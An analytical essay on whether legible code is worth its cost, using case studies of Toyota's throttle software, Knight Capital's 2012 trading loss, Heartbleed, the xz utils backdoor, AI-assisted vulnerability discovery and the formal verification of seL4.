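Engineers tested the fail-safes by disabling software tasks in real cars. Fifteen of the 24 task shutdowns went undetected in at least one test. In one run with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90 and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, the fail-safe acted only after the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

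The tests are good evidence of what happens after a task dies, but they don't show how often tasks die in ordinary driving, because the engineers shut the tasks down themselves. The car also recorded very little that could settle the question. NASA noted that the event recorder did not register processor restarts, and that investigators had no way to capture the state of the software before an incident.

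### The Bookout trial

The trial concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing one occupant. Philip Koopman (2014), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified against Toyota, says the company's recalls for floor mats and sticky pedals did not cover that model year. Toyota denied that the electronics were at fault and called its own software expert. It blamed the driver, Jean Bookout, and its lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and pressed the brake too late.

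Koopman told the jury that he did not need to look at every global variable to know that the system was unsafe. "Five, ten, okay, fine. 10,000, no, we're done," he said, according to the product-safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013). This is a strong claim to make from a count alone. Global variables make a program harder to check, but some dangerous programs have few of them, and many programs with thousands have never hurt anyone.

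Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had died, because the inspections had found no mechanical fault, a witness had described the driver braking, and the car should have stopped in a shorter distance with the throttle closed. The court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). Koopman says the verdict was based on expert opinions that defects in the software and safety architecture had caused the crash.

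Nobody showed directly that a software fault had occurred in that car. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argues that the jury apparently reached the wrong conclusion because the technical arguments sounded convincing, though they do not survive scrutiny. Its author had worked for carmakers since reviewing the trial materials, and Barr and Koopman had worked for the people suing Toyota, so none of the three is disinterested. In a parallel federal case, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), the judge admitted much of the expert evidence but excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the expert could have tested for it but had not.

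The verdict is weak evidence about legibility. A civil jury decides which explanation of one crash is more probable, and this jury could have found for the plaintiffs because of the fail-safes even if every function had been short and clearly named. NASA's 17 to 34 weeks of checking are more useful evidence because they don't depend on who was right about the crash.

### The cheapest protection for a Toyota driver

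If Task X did stop running, the cheapest protection would probably have been automatic. Barr proposed that the second processor restart the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He said this would add nothing to the cost of each car because the chip already had enough memory and the necessary connections, though Toyota would still have had to pay to develop and test the change.

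NASA, on the other side of the dispute, similarly noted that a brake that overrides the throttle protects the driver whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or a software fault. This includes sticking and trapped pedals, the causes that the U.S. Department of Transportation did accept. The override would not help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake.

Cleaning up more than 250,000 lines of code would have cost far more, and clean code does not stop a hardware fault from corrupting memory. Testing more for such faults would also have been expensive, because Barr counted over 16 million combinations of task deaths alone. Legibility might have helped somebody notice earlier that the throttle control and its fail-safes were in the same task, but an engineer could see that on a one-page diagram of the design without reading any of the functions.

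### Dead code at Knight Capital

Dead code is code that a program no longer uses. NASA found an example in the Camry's software, which set a variable to −1 and in the next line checked whether it was 0. The instructions that depended on the check could never run in normal operation, but they were still in the car's memory, and a corrupted variable could have made them run.

Dead code did far more obvious damage at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, and paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

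Knight's automated router, SMARS, divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. One function that did this was Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program, to use it for something else. This left Power Peg unable to stop when a parent order was filled, but nobody retested it.

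In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Here is a simplified, invented version of the two programs:

```
# New program
if flag == "yes":
    send_to_new_programme(order)

# Old program
if flag == "yes":
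    while shares_filled < order.size:
        send_child_order(order)
```

In the old program, shares_filled stays at 0 because nothing in this part of the code updates it any more, so the loop never ends. Someone reading these lines would have no reason to suspect a problem, since the mistake is elsewhere in the program.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

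### The morning of 1 August 2012

At about 8:01 on the first morning of the programme, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

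Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account called the 33 Account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS from sending orders after the account exceeded it. Knight's monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

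The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which is often a sensible response to trouble after an update. This restored Power Peg on those servers too, and they began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million.

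### What would have stopped it most cheaply

Knight had many chances to prevent the loss. The times in this table are guesses, since the SEC did not estimate them:

| Precaution | Rough effort | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg in 2003 | a few days | no faulty code left to start |
| Retest Power Peg after the 2005 change | a day | the broken counting comes to light |
| Use a new flag in 2012 | an hour | the eighth server doesn't start Power Peg |
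| Have a second technician check the servers | half an hour | someone finds the missed server |
| Turn the "Power Peg disabled" emails into alerts | a day | almost 90 minutes' warning |
| Stop orders automatically at a position limit | several weeks | trading stops soon after it goes wrong |

Having a second technician check the deployment would have been the cheapest safeguard, and the SEC says that a double-check could have averted the event. Deleting Power Peg and choosing a new flag would have made the program more legible and would also have cost little. General work on the readability of SMARS would have done less, because even a well-written new program could not have helped the eighth server, which didn't have it.

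The automatic limit takes the most work but protects against the widest range of mistakes. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At a steady rate, they would have passed the 33 Account's $2 million limit within the first second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and the loss would have been about $14 million if it was proportional to the positions.

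Knight had received a warning that it needed broader protection. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. A check on test data did not prevent the 2012 loss, just as checking the servers would not have prevented the one in 2011. Automatic limits sometimes halt legitimate trading, but Knight already used them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

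Understanding might have been most valuable during the 45 minutes of trading. Somebody who knew what Power Peg was and that the new code reused its flag could have made sense of the emails, and would have had a good reason not to restore the old program. The SEC does not say whether anyone at Knight still knew this nine years after it stopped using Power Peg. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls and had little reason to ask how well the programmers understood their code, so its order's emphasis on missing controls is not evidence that understanding mattered less. Research on diagnosis under pressure offers more direct evidence of how much understanding matters.

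### One loss against years of saved effort

If a programmer's day cost $1,000 and Knight saved 20 days a year from 2003 to 2012 by leaving dead code in place and skipping checks, it would have saved $180,000 over nine years and then lost over 2,500 times as much in 45 minutes. For eight of those nine years, anyone who compared the cost of the precautions with their visible benefits would have concluded that they were a waste of time.

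The comparison still doesn't prove that the precautions were worthwhile in advance, because that depends on how likely the loss was. Precautions that cost $20,000 a year pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by more than about 1 in 23,000. If they lower it by 1 in 1,000, q is $460,000 a year, far more than the precautions cost. If they lower it by 1 in 100,000, q is only $4,600 a year, and the company loses money on them. The SEC's order is compatible with either reduction. Knight is famous because it failed, and nobody has counted the brokers that left old code on their servers for decades without trouble.

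A company may reasonably spend more than the average loss to prevent a loss that could put it out of business. Knight had significant capital problems after its trading loss, and eleven months later its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

An estimate of legibility's value should also exclude losses that a cheaper measure would prevent. If precautions that make code more legible lower the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000, they are worth $46,000 a year to a broker without automatic limits. With a $200 million limit in place, the same disaster costs $14 million and the precautions are worth $1,400 a year, much less than the cost of 20 days of work. Such limits reduce the value of legibility mainly in systems that can measure the harm they are doing and stop safely, such as a trading router. A program that slowly corrupts customers' records may run for months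 before anyone notices.

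## Security flaws hidden in hard-to-read code

A server may leak its users' passwords while otherwise working normally, so an automatic limit like the one Knight needed would not stop it. Its owner depends on somebody finding the flaw before an attacker does. Many security specialists believe that reviewers miss such flaws in code they struggle to follow. This is plausible, because a reviewer who needs an hour to work out what a function normally does has less time to consider what it would do with input designed to break it.

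### The missing check behind Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites and phones use to encrypt their connections. A computer using the encryption protocol TLS can send a "heartbeat", a short message that the other computer sends back to show that the connection still works. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length.

Suppose a visitor sends the word "bird" and the number 4. The server copies four bytes from its memory, starting at the "b", and returns "bird". An attacker sends the same word with the number 60,000. OpenSSL did not compare this number with the real length of the data, so it returned "bird" followed by the next 59,996 bytes in its memory, which could include passwords or the site's private encryption key. Here is a simplified, invented version of the code:

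```
# Without the check
reply = memory[start : start + claimed_length]

# With the check
if claimed_length <= actual_length:
    reply = memory[start : start + claimed_length]
```

The flaw first appeared in a version released in March 2012. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites using TLS. A team at Google found the flaw by reading the code in March 2014, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately by testing twelve days later. The repair took only a few lines.

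### Why tools and reviewers missed it

David Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, examined why nobody had found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL sooner, even though it was a well-known type of mistake. People regularly ran static analysis tools on OpenSSL, but most of these tools could not have detected the flaw. Wheeler blamed the complexity of the code, which reached its data through several layers of references. However, a user at a government laboratory reported that one tool, CQual++, did find the flaw.

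Ordinary tests missed Heartbleed because programmers mostly test what happens when the input is correct. Fuzzing, which means sending a program huge numbers of partly random inputs, covers incorrect input too. But most fuzzers detect only crashes, and a program that reads too much memory usually keeps running.

A human reviewer had also approved the change. Clearer code might have helped, but the mistake was a missing line, so the existing lines could all look correct. Wheeler suggests that reviewers use a checklist and confirm that the program checks all data from untrusted sources. Legible code would make this easier, but a reviewer without the checklist could still miss the flaw.

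OpenSSL also managed memory unusually, often keeping blocks it had finished with for reuse instead of returning them to the operating system. This saved time on some systems, but it interfered with protections that crash a program when it misuses memory. A crash would have revealed the flaw and kept the data secret.

Two researchers at first misread this memory code. They reported that it cut large blocks into smaller ones, which would have stopped special testing tools from detecting Heartbleed. Wheeler and another programmer, Chris Rohlf, later read the code and found that it did not split blocks. This misreading is better evidence of the harm done by illegible code than the missing check is, because the specialists were trying to understand this particular code.

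Other parts of OpenSSL were also hard to read. OpenSSL's *Beyond reformatting* (2015) gives an example of code that applied only if six settings were all absent, and raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably tell when that was. In a talk published by OpenBSD (2014), which develops a security-focused operating system, the programmer Ted Unangst described 1,000-line functions that he considered impossible to audit.

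### Legibility compared with tests and money

A single test with a false length would have exposed Heartbleed, and whoever wrote the test would not have needed to understand the rest of OpenSSL. Better fuzzing would also have found it. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined a fuzzer with Address Sanitizer, a free tool that crashes a program when it reads memory it shouldn't, and found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. The fuzzer had improved since 2014, but Address Sanitizer had been available since 2012. Most programming languages other than C would have blocked the attack automatically, although rewriting OpenSSL in one of them would have taken a great deal of work.

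Because these cheaper measures would have been enough, Heartbleed adds little to the estimated value of legibility. Wheeler suspects that simplifying code makes it more secure, but says he has seen no rigorous data to support this.

More money and people also made a large difference. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had at most one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. By the end of 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, and new funding paid for four full-time developers. Between 2014 and 2016, people found 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, or about 30 a year, compared with four a year before. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed.

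The developers made the code more legible and added tests in the same period, so Walden's figures can't be used to separate the two effects. In February 2015 they reformatted all the code, and average cyclomatic complexity fell by 7.3 per cent. The number of test programs in OpenSSL rose from 42 to 152. Walden found 16 vulnerability records that say how the flaw was discovered, and all 16 cite fuzzing. This suggests that testing mattered more than reading, but the other 161 records don't give a method, and people who use a tool may be more likely to mention it.

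Hard-to-read code may also have been one reason the project had so few people. Walden says the difficulty of the code discouraged newcomers. Only 51 people had contributed code before Heartbleed, while 554 did in the next five and a half years, although most contributed only once. Publicity and funding probably account for much of this increase.

An earlier OpenSSL failure fits the claim about legibility better. In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of Linux, changed OpenSSL's random number generator to get rid of a warning from a testing tool. According to Wheeler, the programmer did not really understand the code and asked for help, but its complexity made it hard for others to see that the change broke the generator. An ordinary test might not have caught the flaw, because numbers that an attacker can guess may still look random.

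### What the clean-up removed

After Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers turned a copy of OpenSSL into LibreSSL, and Google turned another into BoringSSL. Both groups deleted support for old computers and outdated forms of encryption, and LibreSSL's developers also reformatted the code to make it easier to read.

Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, used the copies as a natural experiment. They identified 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL when the groups copied it but that nobody had publicly reported by 11 July 2014, about three months later. They then checked which of these were still in each copy on that date:

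| | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code removed | about 60,000 (22%) | about 180,000 (about 70%) |
| Vulnerabilities no longer present | 15 of 59 (25%) | 24 of 59 (41%) |

LibreSSL lost about as many vulnerabilities as one would expect from deleting 22 per cent of the code at random. Google's BoringSSL lost fewer than expected. The code Google deleted had about 0.13 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the code it kept had about 0.39. People may have searched harder for flaws in the code that was still in use.

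These results support having less code to trust, but they do not show that tidier code helps reviewers. After skilled programmers spent three months cleaning up LibreSSL, 44 of the 59 vulnerabilities remained. The count leaves out flaws that OpenSSL fixed during those months, so it may miss some that the clean-up helped to expose. Three months is also a short time for the benefits of legibility to appear.

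Unangst's talk describes how he removed a flaw without finding it. In May 2014 he deleted a little-used login feature because it made critical functions too hard to audit. In July someone privately reported a bug in that code to OpenSSL's developers. Their fix, released in August, broke the feature.

### Predicting vulnerabilities from complexity

If hard-to-read code hides flaws, complex files should contain more of them. Researchers test this by building models that flag files as probably vulnerable. A model's recall is the share of vulnerable files it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable.

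*Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (2019) describes a model that used complexity, past changes and past faults to predict which Firefox files were vulnerable. It found more than 80 per cent of the vulnerable files, but also wrongly flagged more than 20 per cent of the safe ones. If 30 of 1,000 files were vulnerable and the rates were exactly 80 and 20 per cent, the model would flag 24 vulnerable files and 194 safe ones, so only 11 per cent of the flagged files would be vulnerable.

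A tool's precision, the share of the code it flags that is actually vulnerable, depends heavily on how rare vulnerable code is. In an example from *SAGA* (2026), precision drops from 82 to 33 per cent when the vulnerable share of the code falls from 50 to 10 per cent, even though the tool distinguishes vulnerable from safe code equally well in both cases. Testing a model on equal numbers of safe and vulnerable files can therefore make it look far more useful than it would be in practice.

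Even 11 per cent precision would help a team decide which files to read first. Reviewers would find 24 vulnerable files among the 218 flagged, compared with six or seven among 218 chosen at random. Models for Windows Vista had the opposite weakness, with high precision but low recall, so a team that read only the files they flagged would have missed many vulnerable ones.

Other studies differ on how strong the link is. *On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020) cites one study that found a positive correlation across 52 releases of Firefox and another that found no significant connection. *LEOPARD* (2019) ranked functions in 11 projects by how likely they were to be vulnerable, and complexity measures contributed most to its success.

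As with ordinary defects, the amount of code may explain much of the link between complexity and vulnerabilities. Blessing and colleagues found about one vulnerability for every thousand lines added to OpenSSL across four versions. They report a correlation of 0.8 between lines added and vulnerabilities introduced, but the figures in their paper give 0.4. Four versions are also too few to show much. Average complexity hardly differed between the versions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of size.

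The measures are also a poor guide to whether people can understand the code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) uses 12 measures of complexity, including the number of loops, local variables and function parameters. None of them covers whether the names are clear or whether anybody wrote down the reasons for the design. A function that does a difficult job will score badly even if its author explained it well.

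Counts of known vulnerabilities also depend on how hard people look and what they report. From 2010 to 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, although dozens of OpenSSL's flaws were also in the other two, which began as copies of its code. The correlation between complexity and known vulnerabilities will be too strong if specialists search complex code more thoroughly because they expect to find flaws there, and too weak if flaws in illegible code are so hard to find that nobody reports them.

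### The xz utils backdoor

Somebody deliberately put a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, into two releases of the xz utils from February and March 2024. The xz utils are free programs for compressing files. On some Linux systems, the SSH software, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, loads part of their code.

Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. One was named "bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz" (Patrakov, 2024). Reviewers could not have read it as source code, and a file of meaningless bytes with this name would not seem suspicious, because a compression program needs damaged files to test how it handles them.

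The test files did nothing by themselves. Another part of the backdoor, in the instructions for building the program, extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished library. This part was only in the packages that the project released for others to install. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that somebody who looked at the public repository would have seen nothing wrong.

The programmer Andres Freund found the backdoor because logins on a test version of Debian were slow and using too much processing power. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says he first suspected Debian's package but then traced the problem to xz itself.

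More readable source code would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because users installed a release containing build instructions that were not in the repository reviewers read. An automatic comparison of the release with the repository could have revealed those instructions. But releases often contain generated files that are not in the repository either, so somebody would still have had to work out which differences were harmless.

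A different kind of understanding did help Freund. He knew roughly how long a login should take and investigated when it took longer. A backdoor that caused no delay might have lasted much longer. Nobody knows how many such backdoors exist, so his discovery does not show that curious users are a reliable defence.

### AI systems that find old flaws

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found flaws that people had missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave copies of the model a program and its source code and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each copy focused on a different file and could run the program to test suspected flaws.

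The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, whose developers had made LibreSSL, for 27 years. When another computer reported which range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. This was normally harmless, but code elsewhere would crash if the start was both below one point and above another. OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtracting them, which gives the wrong sign if they are more than about two billion apart. An attacker could therefore choose a start that met both conditions, which would otherwise be impossible, and crash the computer.

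Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame, starting from 0, and used 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with 65,536, so that the last slice was number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat that slice as an empty position and write outside the proper area of memory. The mistake dated from 2003, and a refactoring in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the vulnerability critical.

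In both cases, each line could look reasonable to a reader who did not connect it with code elsewhere. A comment saying that slice numbers must stay below 65,535 might have prevented the second flaw, but somebody would have had to think of the limit to write it.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and produced several dozen other findings. It cost less than $20,000, which would pay for 20 days of a programmer's work at $1,000 a day, but this excludes the time people spent checking and repairing the flaws. Address Sanitizer can confirm whether a reported memory error is real, so very few of the memory errors reported were false. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

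Outsiders could not check most of the claims made by Anthropic, which sells language models, because over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched when it published the report. However, human experts reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic and had already released some of the fixes.

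These discoveries show that years of human reading and conventional fuzzing missed flaws even in well-known projects. Human reading could still have been useful, because a search for the remaining flaws doesn't count those that reviewers had already removed. In a 2009 experiment that Wheeler cites, a human audit of one program found 15 serious vulnerabilities, while one static analysis tool found six and another found one. Language models have changed that comparison, but careful reading was probably the best method available for a long time.

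If machines can find most flaws in code that people struggle to read, legibility becomes less valuable for finding them. But attackers can run the same searches, so owners have less time to fix the flaws, and a rushed fix can do harm if nobody understands the surrounding code. Machine reviewers also have to examine the right files. One that read only the source code in the xz repository would have missed the build instructions that activated the backdoor, just as human reviewers did.

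## Keeping security-critical code small enough to verify

Since people and tools both miss flaws, another approach is to reduce the amount of code in which a flaw would be dangerous. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. Shrinking it leaves people fewer lines to understand, which saves effort even if each line is as hard to read as before.

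In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list "economy of mechanism" as a design principle, meaning that a design should be as simple and small as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

### Moving code out of the kernel

Much of a computer's trusted base is usually the kernel, the part of the operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Linux has a monolithic kernel, which includes file systems, network software and device drivers (programs that operate particular pieces of hardware). A microkernel keeps only a few basic mechanisms. The rest runs as ordinary programs, called servers, which exchange messages through the kernel:

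```
MONOLITHIC SYSTEM            MICROKERNEL SYSTEM

Ordinary programs            Ordinary programs
  applications                 applications
                               file system
                               network software
                               device drivers
------------------------------------------------
Kernel                       Kernel
  file system                  message passing
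  network software             memory protection
  device drivers               scheduling
  message passing
  memory protection
  scheduling
------------------------------------------------
Hardware                     Hardware
```

Suppose a webcam driver has a flaw that lets an attacker run code. In the monolithic system, the attacker gains control of the whole computer, including the password manager's memory. In the microkernel system, the attacker controls the webcam and anything else the driver has permission to use. The password manager's trusted base in that system is only the kernel and the few servers it relies on.

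Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, put the Linux kernel at 26 million lines. At half a bug per thousand lines, the most optimistic estimate they cite, Linux would have about 13,000 bugs, and a microkernel of 8,700 lines would have four or five.

### How the seL4 team proved its kernel correct

seL4 is a microkernel of that size. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved mathematically that its C code does what its specification says, which they believe nobody had done before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

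The team described the kernel at three levels. For the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, the abstract specification lets it pick any ready program, or none. A more detailed specification requires it to go through the ready programs in order of priority. The C code does this with lists in memory. The team proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one does. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

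Most of the work on the proof linking the two specifications went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One invariant might be that every list of waiting programs ends properly. The team then had to show that nothing in the kernel could break it, which is harder when many functions use the same global variable for different purposes. Thousands of shared variables like those in Toyota's throttle software would have made such a proof extremely laborious. Klein and colleagues found that designing for proof repeatedly led to a simpler and better design, so here designing for proof and designing for legibility largely coincided.

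Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. It is 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team started proving it correct. The proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, but they could often crash the kernel or create security flaws. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to mean that no device needed attention, but one part of the code checked for 0 instead. Proving the detailed specification correct had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them because of bugs.

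### What the proof takes for granted

The 2009 proof holds only if the hardware, the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code. This proof took another two person-years and removed the compiler from the list. The other assumptions remained, so the proof does not protect against a faulty processor.

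The specification could also be wrong. In 2009 the team conceded that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is easier for people to check because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are expressed in the same notation.

The team later proved that the specification enforces certain security rules, such as that programs cannot change data without permission. This work revealed several ways information could leak between programs. Some of them surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years, even though the kernel is small and carefully designed. Anyone who builds a system on seL4 has to configure it to prevent these leaks.

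### Cost per line and cost per change

In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line. With the tools already available, they expected a similar new kernel to cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for a lower level of assurance was $1,000 per line. The 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, which the researchers later called an embarrassing typo. The comparison probably favors seL4, because conventional estimates can include official evaluation and certification. A $1,000 estimate from the company Green Hills included both, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, who helped develop seL4.

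It is less clear how much more work a verified kernel takes than an ordinary one. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new verified kernel would take eight person-years, only twice the four they give for an unverified one. But the figure of four comes from a formula based on code length. seL4 itself took 2.2 person-years without its proof, and an earlier microkernel, Pistachio, took about six. Compared with those two kernels, a verified one could take anywhere from a third more work to almost four times as much.

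The team also had to update the proof whenever it changed the kernel:

| Change | Time to design and write | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New command combining existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |
| New kind of single-use permission | not reported | about 1 year |

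The last change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Proof therefore tends to make the saving on each change (s in the break-even condition) negative. Most of the return has to come from the losses prevented (q), although the team also saves the time it would otherwise spend fixing bugs in the verified code.

### Which Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

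Biggs and colleagues estimated the effect on security by examining all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system based on seL4 that could do everything Linux does. On it ran a bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the display. For each vulnerability, two of the researchers separately judged whether an attacker could still harm this application, and the third decided when they disagreed. They left out three vulnerabilities for lack of information:

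| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the threat | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless devices, which the imaginary application didn't use. One of the five was in a touchscreen driver that could overwrite a phone's start-up software and so take control before the kernel started.

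Most of the benefit comes from isolation. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that the design removes, isolation alone would remove 33, without any proof or any better understanding of the faulty driver.

The ratings depend on assumptions about the application. If an attacker controls the file system, an application's files can stay secret only if the application encrypts them. In their text, Biggs and colleagues rate one file-system flaw as a threat only to the files' availability, but in their full list they rate it as a threat to secrecy and integrity too.

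The researchers put their statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but that figure assumes the vulnerabilities are independent. Twelve of the 43 in the fourth row have almost consecutive catalogue numbers and identical ratings, so they may well come from a few related pieces of code. The raters also knew which result would favour their group's kernel. They could not count the new flaws that the imaginary system's servers and permissions would introduce, because the system had no code.

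### Does the complexity just move elsewhere?

Making a kernel smaller moves some of its complexity elsewhere. A microkernel system still needs drivers and file systems, and somebody has to decide which server may talk to which. Klein and colleagues moved decisions about memory allocation out of seL4, but admit that the program making them is still part of the trusted base. They also say that making the kernel so small made its parts more dependent on each other.

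Moving code can still help, because it limits what a flaw can damage. The benefit is greatest for services that an application can do without. A flaw in the file system still threatens every application that stores unencrypted data in it, which helps explain why the figure in the fourth row of the table is so large.

### The price in speed

An application on a monolithic system can request a file directly from the kernel. On a microkernel, the request goes through the kernel to a server and back, which requires twice as many switches into and out of the kernel. Microkernels had a reputation for being slow in the 1980s, but later designs made passing these requests much faster.

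Verification made seL4 slightly slower. Sending a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the fastest unverified one, a difference of less than a tenth of a microsecond on the test machine. Some of the speed of unverified code may also come from mistakes. An early unverified version took 224 cycles, but while working on the proof, the team found that it handled some rare cases wrongly. The extra checks to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles, until the team found other optimizations.

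The delay in responding to urgent hardware signals was a bigger problem. The team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, but thought that about 60 would be possible if it did not have to verify the kernel. This is one of the few estimates of l, the yearly value of the performance an owner gives up. For most products l would be close to zero, but a machine that has to react within 100 microseconds could not rely on the verified kernel.

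### Who would pay for a proof?

Nobody could prove all of Linux correct by this method. Cog Systems' *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a repost from Heiser's blog, says the proof effort grows with the square of code size. Linux is about 3,000 times as long as seL4, so its proof would take about nine million times as much work.

A company can still run Linux on top of a verified kernel. Klein and colleagues describe a secure access controller that runs two copies of Linux in separate components. An attacker who takes over one copy can do whatever that component has permission to do, but the kernel protects the other component's memory.

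At the researchers' rates, the roughly six extra person-years for a new verified kernel would cost about $800,000. If the proof lowered the yearly chance of a $100 million recall by 1 in 1,000, it would save an average of $100,000 a year and break even after eight years, ignoring discounting and later changes to the kernel. The maker of a photo-editing program has much less to lose. But companies can split the cost by sharing one verified kernel.

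### Proofs written by language models

Language models could make proofs much less work to write. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small model to suggest the next step of a proof. Isabelle tries each suggestion, other tools repair failed steps or rule out dead ends, and the search continues from the most promising point. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, where an earlier system proved less than 10 per cent. Experts using it needed 71 per cent less effort on average to write proofs.

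Klein and colleagues allow six person-years for a new kernel's proof. If a team saved 71 per cent of that, the whole kernel would take about four person-years, the same as their formula gives for an unverified one. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers gave the system the theorems to prove, whereas a team with a new kernel also has to work out which invariants it needs.

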